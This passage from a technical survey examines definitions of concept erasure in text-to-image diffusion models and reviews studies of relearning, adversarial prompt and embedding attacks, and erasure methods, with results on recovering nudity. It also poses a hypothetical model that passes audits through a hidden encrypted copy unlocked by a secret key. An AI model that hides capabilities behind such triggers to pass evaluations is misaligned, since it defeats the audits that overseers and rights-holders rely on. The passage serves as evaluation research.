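The effort needed to recover a concept depends on the concept and on which weights the erasure method edited. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls returned after fine-tuning on only 50 images when ESD had edited the weights outside the cross-attention layers. Van Gogh's style took longer to return after the same kind of edit, and it didn't return at all when ESD had edited only cross-attention. The paper attributes this difference to standard fine-tuning, which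 updates the same weights as the first kind of edit and so can reverse it directly. If so, the style failed to return partly because the procedure trained the wrong weights, and $\mathcal A$ should include procedures that train the cross-attention weights.

### Comparison with a retrained model

Mandal and Gottwald ran the missing control, though on much smaller models. They trained image generators called variational autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They then made the first model forget the digit 1 and the second forget male faces. For each collection, they also trained a model from scratch without the unwanted class. Every model then received 50 updates on 20 images of that class. Their score is

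$$\Delta=\frac{|p^{(50)}-p^{(0)}|}{|p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(50)}-p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(0)}|},$$

where $p^{(t)}$ is the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class after $t$ updates. If the unlearned model's share rose from 0.01 to 0.31 and the retrained model's from 0.02 to 0.22, the score would be 1.5.

Four unlearning methods that kept image quality close to the original gave opposite results on the two datasets. On MNIST they scored between 0.26 and 0.29, meaning the unlearned models regained the digit 1 more slowly than the retrained model learned it. On CelebA they scored between 1.33 and 1.53, meaning the unlearned models regained the removed concept faster. A method that passes a relative test on one concept may therefore fail on another. Gradient ascent achieved a perfect score of 0 on MNIST, but only by ruining the model, whose FID rose from 20.7 to 612 (lower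 is better).

Mandal and Gottwald take the low MNIST scores as a sign of successful forgetting, but a model that matched the retrained one would score 1. A score of 0.3 means that unlearning made the digit harder to learn than it is for a model that never saw it. Such a model passes the relative version, which is one-sided, but would fail a definition that requires it to be indistinguishable from the retrained model.

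Each score comes from a single run, with 128 generated images per measurement. If the true share is 30%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the small differences between methods could be sampling noise. The gap between the two collections is much larger.

The relearning test detected something that a membership inference attack missed. On CelebA, the attack did no better than chance at telling whether a face had been in the training data, either before or after unlearning.

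Mandal and Gottwald also worked with a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, but training a second model without the unwanted class was too expensive. In their experiments, ESD was particularly resistant to relearning, whereas Liu and Zhang found that objects erased with ESD returned almost completely. The two studies used different models and recovery procedures, so both findings could be correct.

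### Training a model to resist relearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, try to raise the cost of recovery directly. During training, their method repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on images of the unwanted concept. It then adjusts the original so that this fine-tuning would have worked less well. For one fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the extra quantity to minimise is approximately

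$$-L_f+\tau\|g_f\|^2+\tau\zeta\,g_f^{\top}g_r,$$

where $L_f$ is the model's error on images of the concept, $g_f$ is the gradient of that error, $g_r$ is the gradient of its error on harmless images and $\zeta$ is a weight. The first term keeps the error on the concept high. The second makes its gradient small, which slows relearning. The third pushes the two gradients in opposing directions, so that learning the concept damages related abilities. If $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.5,0.2)$, a fine-tuning step of size 0.1 lowers the error on the concept by about 0.1 and raises the error on harmless images by about 0.05.

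Gao and colleagues tested this on nudity. The next table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity after fine-tuning on pictures made from several harmful prompts. The base model's score was 97.18%. (The ESD here edited all the network's weights.)

| Method | Before | 50 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.34 | 32.39 | 56.34 | 55.63 |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0.00 | 2.11 | 26.06 | 33.10 |
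| UCE | 16.90 | 36.62 | 44.37 | 36.62 |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.41 | 24.65 | 28.17 | 25.35 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 16.20 | 19.72 | 22.54 |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.23 | 7.04 | 10.56 | 13.38 |

ESD with meta-unlearning passes at a ceiling of 10% and a budget of 50 steps, but fails at 100 steps. Meta-unlearning slowed recovery but didn't prevent it. The damage to related abilities also faded. After a model trained this way had been fine-tuned on nude images for one step, its pictures for "woman" had no human features, but by the twelfth step it was drawing women again, though not well.

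Nudity also returned without any attempt to restore it. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures, the UCE model's score rose from 16.90% to 26.76%. With meta-unlearning, it rose only from 1.41% to 4.23%. If effort were measured by the number of images of the concept used, this recovery would count as zero effort.

Meta-unlearning made the model more resistant to fine-tuning but gave almost no protection against UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for prompts and leaves the weights unchanged. The attack succeeded 64.79% of the time against RECE alone and 62.68% against RECE with meta-unlearning.

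Meta-unlearning also makes slow relearning weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing. The retrained reference was not trained to resist relearning, so a model that still holds the concept could take longer to fine-tune than one that never learned it. Such a model would pass the relative version.

### The worst of a fixed set of attacks

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* defines resistance by the most successful attack in a fixed set:

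$$R(\hat\theta;\mathcal A)=\max_{\pi\in\mathcal A}A_\pi(\hat\theta).$$

$A_\pi$ is the success rate of attack $\pi$, averaged over the erased concepts. The weights stay fixed throughout. The aim is to erase as thoroughly as possible on ordinary prompts while keeping both $R$ and the damage to other concepts below chosen limits.

The paper used five attacks. Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search for prompts, RECALL optimises an input image, and the paper's own attack, IVO, optimises the starting noise. The table gives the worst average attack success rate over six concepts for three erasure methods, including the paper's own, CeFlune.

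| Erasure method | Worst of the three prompt attacks | Worst of all five |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 24.84% | 59.58% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.65% | 62.08% |
| CeFlune | 26.59% | 45.00% |

Both the pass/fail results and the ranking depend on the choice of attacks. With a limit of 30%, all three methods pass against the prompt attacks and fail against the full set. CeFlune also moves from last place to first under the full set.

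The attacks also had unequal budgets. For each prompt, IVO started from five inverted pictures of the concept and generated 30 candidate images. It then chose among those in which the detector found the concept, if there were any. Even if each candidate independently had only a 2% chance of showing the concept, at least one of the 30 would show it with probability $1-0.98^{30}\approx45\%$, so a limit on $R$ means little unless the definition also limits the number of attempts.

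This definition holds the weights fixed, so it does not cover fine-tuning, which the paper examines separately. A model could therefore meet any limit on $R$ and still relearn the concept after a few updates.

### Where a proof can replace the search

For a much narrower class of adversaries, a proof can show that no procedure succeeds. *LEACE* (2023) considers adversaries who try to predict a label from a representation $x$, a vector that a neural network computes internally. They may use only linear predictors, of the form $b+Wx$. A representation "linearly guards" a label if no such predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex measure of error.

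LEACE proves that this condition holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every label. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every vector with the average for its label never increases a linear predictor's expected error. If those averages are equal, the replacement makes all the vectors identical, so a constant guess does just as well.

Its eraser makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors, among all transformations of the form $Px+b$:

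$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the overall average, $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and pictures of horses differ from others only in the average of the first coordinate. LEACE sets the first coordinate to its overall average for every picture and leaves the second unchanged.

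After LEACE removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE meets a version of the absolute definition exactly, with no limit on the adversary's computing time, because linear predictors are simple enough to analyse completely.

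The guarantee still depends on how one measures success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be useful for ranking even when the averages are equal. Suppose a representation is a single number. It is 0 for every picture without a horse. For pictures with a horse, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a randomly chosen picture with a horse scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without one 90% of the time. A nonlinear rule that checks whether the number is 0 identifies every picture with a horse.

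An image generator contains many nonlinear operations, so its later layers could use such a rule. LEACE's guarantee also applies to the distribution of inputs used to calculate the averages, but users can enter prompts very different from those inputs. Anyone who has the weights can also delete the eraser or fine-tune the layers after it. A proof about linear predictors of one representation therefore does not bound how often the finished images show a horse.

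### Passing by hiding the concept

As with the ceiling over every prompt, experiments can refute the absolute version but not confirm it, because somebody may later find a better recovery procedure. Recovery methods are still improving. For example, *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) presents one relearning procedure for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, whereas earlier procedures were closely tied to a single model family.

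In the relative version, a better procedure can change the verdict in either direction. If a new procedure could train either model to generate horses in 15 updates, the erased model in the example would go from failing to passing, although it hadn't changed, because it would no longer learn horses faster than the other model.

A more basic problem is that a model can meet the definition by hiding the concept well. LEACE conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. It adds that a representation could store the concept in encrypted form, which would be infeasible to decode under standard assumptions.

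The same trick would work for a whole model. A developer could take the retrained reference, attach an encrypted copy of the base model, and add a rule that decrypts and runs the copy whenever a prompt contains a secret random 128-bit key. Without the key, the combined model draws the same pictures as the reference and takes the same 200 updates to learn horses, so it passes the relative version. Guessing the key would take about $10^{38}$ attempts, so it also passes the absolute version at any budget where the reference does. Yet anyone who knows the key can get horses at the base model's rate of 0.95 with a single prompt.

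A usable definition has to restrict $\mathcal A$ to what people without secret information can do. If $\mathcal A$ also included procedures that rely on such information, the model would fail, because typing the key takes very little effort. But the reference would fail too, because a one-step update turns it into the base model. The restricted definition measures the effort needed to reach the concept, not whether the concept is absent. That could satisfy a developer who wants to keep strangers from generating nudity, but not one who has promised to delete an artist's work from the model.

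## Which definitions imply which, and which methods could meet them

Some definitions of concept removal are stricter versions of others, so a model that meets the stricter definition also meets the weaker one. This holds only if both definitions use the same concept detector and preservation requirement.

### From embeddings to prompts to averages

If no embedding gives a concept rate above $\varepsilon$, no text prompt can either, because the text encoder turns every prompt into an embedding. If no prompt gives a rate above $\varepsilon$, no weighted average of those rates can be above $\varepsilon$, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

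Neither implication works in reverse. The invented erased model has an average rate of 0.0057 but a rate of 0.45 for the jockey prompt. It would stay under a ceiling of 0.5 for all four example prompts, but it would exceed the same ceiling over embeddings if some embedding raised its rate to 0.70.

An average does limit the concept rate for common prompts. If the average is $a$ and a prompt makes up a share $q$ of use, its rate is at most $a/q$. An average of 0.0057 therefore limits the rate to 0.285 for "a horse" and 0.57 for the jockey prompt. For a prompt that makes up one in a thousand requests, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't constrain the rate.

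Even the best possible edit under an average limit can do badly on the most obvious prompt. George and colleagues show that the distribution closest to the base model's, given such a limit, multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{-\beta E}$ and then rescales for each prompt. $E$ is the amount of concept evidence in the image, and $\beta$ depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose $E$ is 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. Matching the erased model's average of 0.0057 then requires a factor of about 0.0195, and the rate for "a horse" becomes

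$$\frac{0.95\times0.0195}{0.95\times0.0195+0.05}\approx0.27.$$

The rate for the jockey prompt falls to 0.03. The average matches the erased model's, but more than a quarter of the images for "a horse" still show a horse.

The best embedding can't do worse than the best prompt, so if an embedding attack recovers a concept less often than a prompt attack, its search must have missed better embeddings. Lu and colleagues got this result for two erasure methods. After gradient ascent, adversarial prompts recovered the concept in 6.5% of images, but a learned embedding did so in only 0.6%. After Task Vector, the figures were 10.3% and 6.2%. The embedding search probably missed better candidates because it fitted a vector for a single word, while the prompt attack could change several words.

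### What matching weights guarantees

A procedure whose edited models have weights indistinguishable from the retrained reference's also matches the reference under every attempt at recovery. Let $T$ be any procedure that takes a model's weights, tries to bring the concept back and returns 1 if it succeeds. If $T$ makes no random choices, the models on which it succeeds form a set $R$, and the definition already covers every such set. If $T$ does make random choices, the same argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and averaging over them gives

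$$\Pr[T(\hat\theta)=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[T(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})=1]+\delta.$$

The inequality also holds with the two models swapped. The proof doesn't limit the budget, so the inequality applies whether the budget is a single prompt, a search over embeddings or a million fine-tuning updates.

An experiment on outputs or relearning can therefore refute a claim about weights. Suppose 100 training updates restored the ability to generate horses in 90% of erased models but in only 1% of retrained ones. With $\delta=0$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln 90\approx4.5$.

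The guarantee compares populations of models, not individual ones. Two models from the same training procedure might need 190 and 210 updates to learn to generate horses, so even a perfectly erased model would relearn them faster than a separately trained reference about half the time. The relative definition of limited effort should therefore compare the effort that relearning typically takes. The guarantee also doesn't protect against someone who kept a copy of the base model.

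Matching the reference doesn't guarantee meeting a low ceiling. In the horse example, a procedure with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ must produce models with an average rate of 0.10 for "a horse", which exceeds a 5% ceiling.

### Why a low concept rate is not a match

A blank model shows that a low ceiling doesn't imply indistinguishability. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in less extreme models. It used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of single objects drawn in 50 artistic styles, to compare erased models with models retrained without the target style. A style classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 98% of images after EDiff, a fine-tuning method, and in 100% after ESD. But when prompted for Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently drew in another style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, even across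 training runs with different random seeds. The erased models' images had inconsistent styles or no marked style.

Cho and colleagues measure the difference with a score called FADE,

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\hat\theta}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which is zero when the two models produce the same images equally often. For diffusion models they estimate it from the two networks' errors in predicting noise. Across their tests on language models and image generators, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference than it had been before.

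In the horse example, if one records only whether an image shows a horse, FADE for "a horse" is 4.37 for the base model and 0.14 for the erased model, so erasure brings the model closer to the reference. An increase in the full score therefore probably comes from what the erased model generates instead of a horse. The estimate assumes that the gap between a model's true likelihood and the approximation used in training is similar for both models, but an edit could change that gap.

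### When near access-freeness gives a ceiling

If the safe model's concept rate never exceeds $r$, the earlier bound on sets of images limits the rate of a $k$-near access-free model to $2^kr$. With $r=0.10$ and $k=1$, the limit is 0.20. At the same $r$, the bound exceeds 1 when $k$ is above about 3.3 bits, so it no longer limits the rate. If the safe model always draws horses, the bound doesn't limit the rate at any $k$. When $k$ varies between prompts, as in Cohen's example of a compliant model that copies, a low rate in the safe model gives no protection on prompts where $k$ is large.

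A low ceiling doesn't imply near access-freeness, because a model that never produces horses may still produce other images far more often than the safe model does. Matching weights implies near access-freeness only when $\delta=0$, and only for outputs averaged over training runs. In that case $k=\varepsilon/\ln2$, which is 1.44 bits at $\varepsilon=1$. If $\delta$ is instead one in a million, and the reference would produce a particular picture with probability $2^{-7680}$, the edited models could produce that picture once in a million images and still meet the definition based on weights. Near access-freeness would then require a $k$ of about 7,660 bits.

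FADE's second term is the average version of near access-freeness, measured in different units. A model with a high FADE score may still satisfy this version, because the high score may come from the first term.

### Which definitions require destruction

Suppose a developer builds a perfect horse detector into the model's decoder, so that any horse comes out as a blank image. The model then meets a limit on horse outputs for every prompt, embedding and starting noise, even though its denoising network retains everything it learned about horses. So a definition that only limits outputs from fixed weights can't require the developer to destroy what the model learned about a concept. Near access-freeness can't either, because it also concerns only outputs.

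Definitions based on recovery effort are harder to satisfy by avoidance, because anyone with the files could delete this detector in one edit. However, a model that hides the concept in an encrypted copy would pass if the permitted recovery procedures had no access to the key.

The definition that requires matching the reference's weights also excludes the encrypted copy. The set $R$ in that definition can be the set of all models with a hidden copy that some 128-bit key unlocks. Nobody could try all the keys, but the definition sets no limit on computation. The model with the encrypted copy is always in this set, and the reference almost never is.

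Even this definition requires destroying knowledge of the concept only down to the reference's level. Lu and colleagues set a stricter ideal, in which a model that has truly lost a concept can't generate it under any circumstances and retains no knowledge of it. A reference that learned manes, hooves and long faces from donkeys and zebras would fail to meet that ideal for horses.

### The methods against the definitions

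The next table presents assessments of eight families of methods. The ceilings are based on a limit of 5%, an accurate independent detector and a preservation requirement that rules out heavy damage to related concepts. The columns on prompts apply to users who can reach the model only through the developer's service, while those on embeddings and relearning apply to users who have the model's files.

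"Contradicted by experiment" means the methods tested so far failed, so a better one could still succeed. "Ruled out" means an argument excludes the whole family. An asterisk marks a definition that nobody seems to have tested the family against.

| Family | Weights match reference | Outputs near access-free | Ceiling, named prompts | Ceiling, every prompt | Ceiling, every embedding | Relearns no faster than reference |
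|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | ruled out | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | possible but unproven | ruled out | ruled out |
| Inference-time steering | ruled out | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | contradicted by experiment | ruled out | ruled out |
| Closed-form edits | ruled out | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | contradicted by experiment | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* |
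| Ordinary fine-tuning | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | contradicted by experiment | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* |
| Adversarially trained fine-tuning | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | contradicted by experiment | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* |
| Gradient ascent | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven | contradicted by experiment | contradicted by experiment | possible but unproven* |
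| Retraining on filtered data | by construction | by construction | possible but unproven | possible but unproven* | possible but unproven* | by construction |
| Shard-and-combine | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Filters and steering leave the base model's weights unchanged. For "a horse", the base model produces an image without a horse 5% of the time, while the reference does so 90% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln18\approx2.9$. Anyone with the files can also remove the filter or the steering and generate horses without retraining.

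A filter on a company's own server could keep the rate of the concept below a ceiling for every prompt. If the definition uses the same classifier as the filter, the measured rate is zero by construction, even if the classifier misses some images of the concept. Whether the service also meets near access-freeness depends on how it replaces blocked images. If it always used the same replacement picture, that picture would appear in most responses to "a horse", although the reference model would almost never produce it. To meet the definition, the service would have to generate new images instead.

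Steering methods have done worse on indirect prompts. Wang and colleagues found the concept in 27.6% of images generated from such prompts after applying SAeUron, which switches off internal features linked to the concept. The concept rarely appeared with SLD, but SLD damaged related concepts too much to meet the preservation requirement.

Closed-form edits can't guarantee matching weights, because that definition has to hold for every training dataset. If the concept is horses and the dataset contains horse pictures plus one picture of a castle, the reference model trains on the castle alone. UCE and RECE change only the cross-attention matrices, so every other layer keeps the weights it learned from horses, and a simple test could distinguish the edited model from the reference. RECE also fails the ceilings over every prompt and every embedding, although it searches for embeddings that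 revive the concept and removes them. Lu and colleagues found the concept in 4.0% of RECE's images from standard prompts, 7.2% with adversarial prompts and 58.2% with a learned embedding.

Fine-tuning often aims at avoidance. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to respond to the target as it would to a broader anchor, so that "Grumpy Cat" produces ordinary cats. This can meet a ceiling for named prompts without removing what the model knows about the target. By the argument about recovery procedures, the output differences that Cho and colleagues found are also evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not produce matching weights.

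Adversarially trained models resist more attacks, but prompt attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time against STEREO and AdvUnlearn. A method that fails over prompts also fails over embeddings, so both cells in the table follow from this result. Gradient ascent only narrowly exceeds the 5% ceiling, at 6.5%. The evidence that it fails over weights comes from audits of a small image classifier, not a text-to-image model.

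The relearning column has so many asterisks because the published comparison with retrained models used much smaller generators.

Retraining on filtered data satisfies the three definitions based on the reference if the filter finds every image of the concept. For near access-freeness, this holds for outputs averaged over training runs. Whether retraining also meets a ceiling depends on the concept. The horse reference fails a 5% ceiling, but the reference for a concept that resembles nothing else in the data might pass.

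The last row assumes that every shard contains enough pictures of horses for its model to draw them. The combined model then draws them too, and anyone with the files can run a single shard's model. If a copyrighted picture appears in only one shard, near access-freeness would hold for that picture by construction.

### Deleting data and controlling behaviour

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) divide the field differently in *Position*, a paper about language models. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only removing a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without it. They treat most other requests to make a model forget as policies about its behaviour. For example, someone has to decide whether forgetting Stephen King covers his biography, his books or film adaptations of them.

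Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression and replacing one association with another as knowledge editing. They class filters as inference-time interventions, which control a system without removing what it has learned. On this view, a ceiling on horses is a policy. Matching the retrained reference is deletion, but it first requires a policy decision about which images count as horses. Triantafillou and colleagues instead distinguish removing listed examples (untraining) from removing the whole concept behind them (unlearning). The two classifications differ when the list is partial and a procedure has to generalise from it to the whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues call that unlearning, but Yoon and colleagues' definition of deletion covers only the listed examples. When the list is complete, untraining and unlearning are the same task, which Yoon and colleagues would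 count as deletion.

Yoon and colleagues' approximate definition is looser than their argument suggests. It allows the distance from the retrained model to be measured by behaviour on a chosen set of prompts instead of by weights. A filter that brought the outputs close enough to the retrained model's would then qualify as unlearning, even though Yoon and colleagues reject filters because they don't change the weights. Their division therefore doesn't match the one between avoidance and destruction. A developer who needs destruction has to require a match in weights.

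Their warning about capabilities does apply to images. They describe a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning, which could refuse every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of the training. Similarly, a model that no longer draws horses may still draw better camels because it once trained on horses. A ceiling permits this improvement, which most developers would welcome, but matching the reference requires removing it.

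### Choosing a definition for a purpose

For a hosted service that accepts only text, the company needs a ceiling on the rate of horse images that holds for every prompt, and avoidance is enough. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding content is often sufficient when the goal is to control outputs. The ceiling should account for repeated attempts, because at a rate of 5% per image, someone who generates 20 images has a 64% chance of getting at least one horse. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a rate of about 0.26% per image.

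Triantafillou and colleagues class unsafe content as something to unlearn, which would mean matching a model retrained without it. That seems the wrong target for a service that wants no nudity, because it penalises a model for producing nudity less often than the retrained model does.

With **openly released weights**, users can supply any embedding and fine-tune the model, so a ceiling over prompts is too weak. An absolute ceiling on all recovery is too strong, because people can teach the concept to a model that never had it. The useful test compares how easily the concept can be recovered from the released model and from the reference, using both embeddings and fine-tuning. If the reference is too expensive to train, Yoon and colleagues suggest openly naming a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint from before the unwanted data entered training. Neither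 would show exactly how a full-size retrained model would behave.

When a person asks a company to delete their photographs, the relevant definition requires the model's weights to match those of a model trained without the photographs. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the exact form for one deleted example at a time, where the distribution of models after deletion equals the distribution of models trained without that example. A low concept rate would be the wrong test, since deleting one person's pictures of a horse shouldn't stop the model from drawing horses.

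Perfect retraining can still expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data under any definition that perfect retraining satisfies. Suppose, for example, that a service publishes the median of seven numbers. Three people supplied 2, 5 and 9, and an attacker supplied four numbers above 100. When the attacker deletes two of their own numbers, the median becomes 9. When they delete the other two, it becomes 5. The attacker has learned two people's numbers even though the service recomputed the median correctly each time. An image generator might not leak in the same way, but a company that handles many deletion requests may need a separate privacy guarantee for the data that remains.

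If an artist wants their works out of the model, the model should match one trained without those works. If the artist instead wants people to stop generating imitations of their style, the definition should set a ceiling on such imitations, which a company can enforce on its own service but not on weights that anyone can download.

Removing an artist's works from the training data wouldn't prevent imitation of their style. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar art, though a manual check still found some artwork in about 0.7% of the images. They also replaced CLIP with a text encoder that had never trained on pictures. They then fine-tuned a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings. 76.2% of participants thought the new model matched the artist's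 style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.

A model that has never seen an artist's work can therefore learn to imitate it from a few dozen examples. The retrained reference would probably violate an absolute limit on recovery at any budget that allowed this many paintings. For released weights, an artist could reasonably ask that the model be no more useful to imitators than one that never saw the work, but not that it make imitation impossible.
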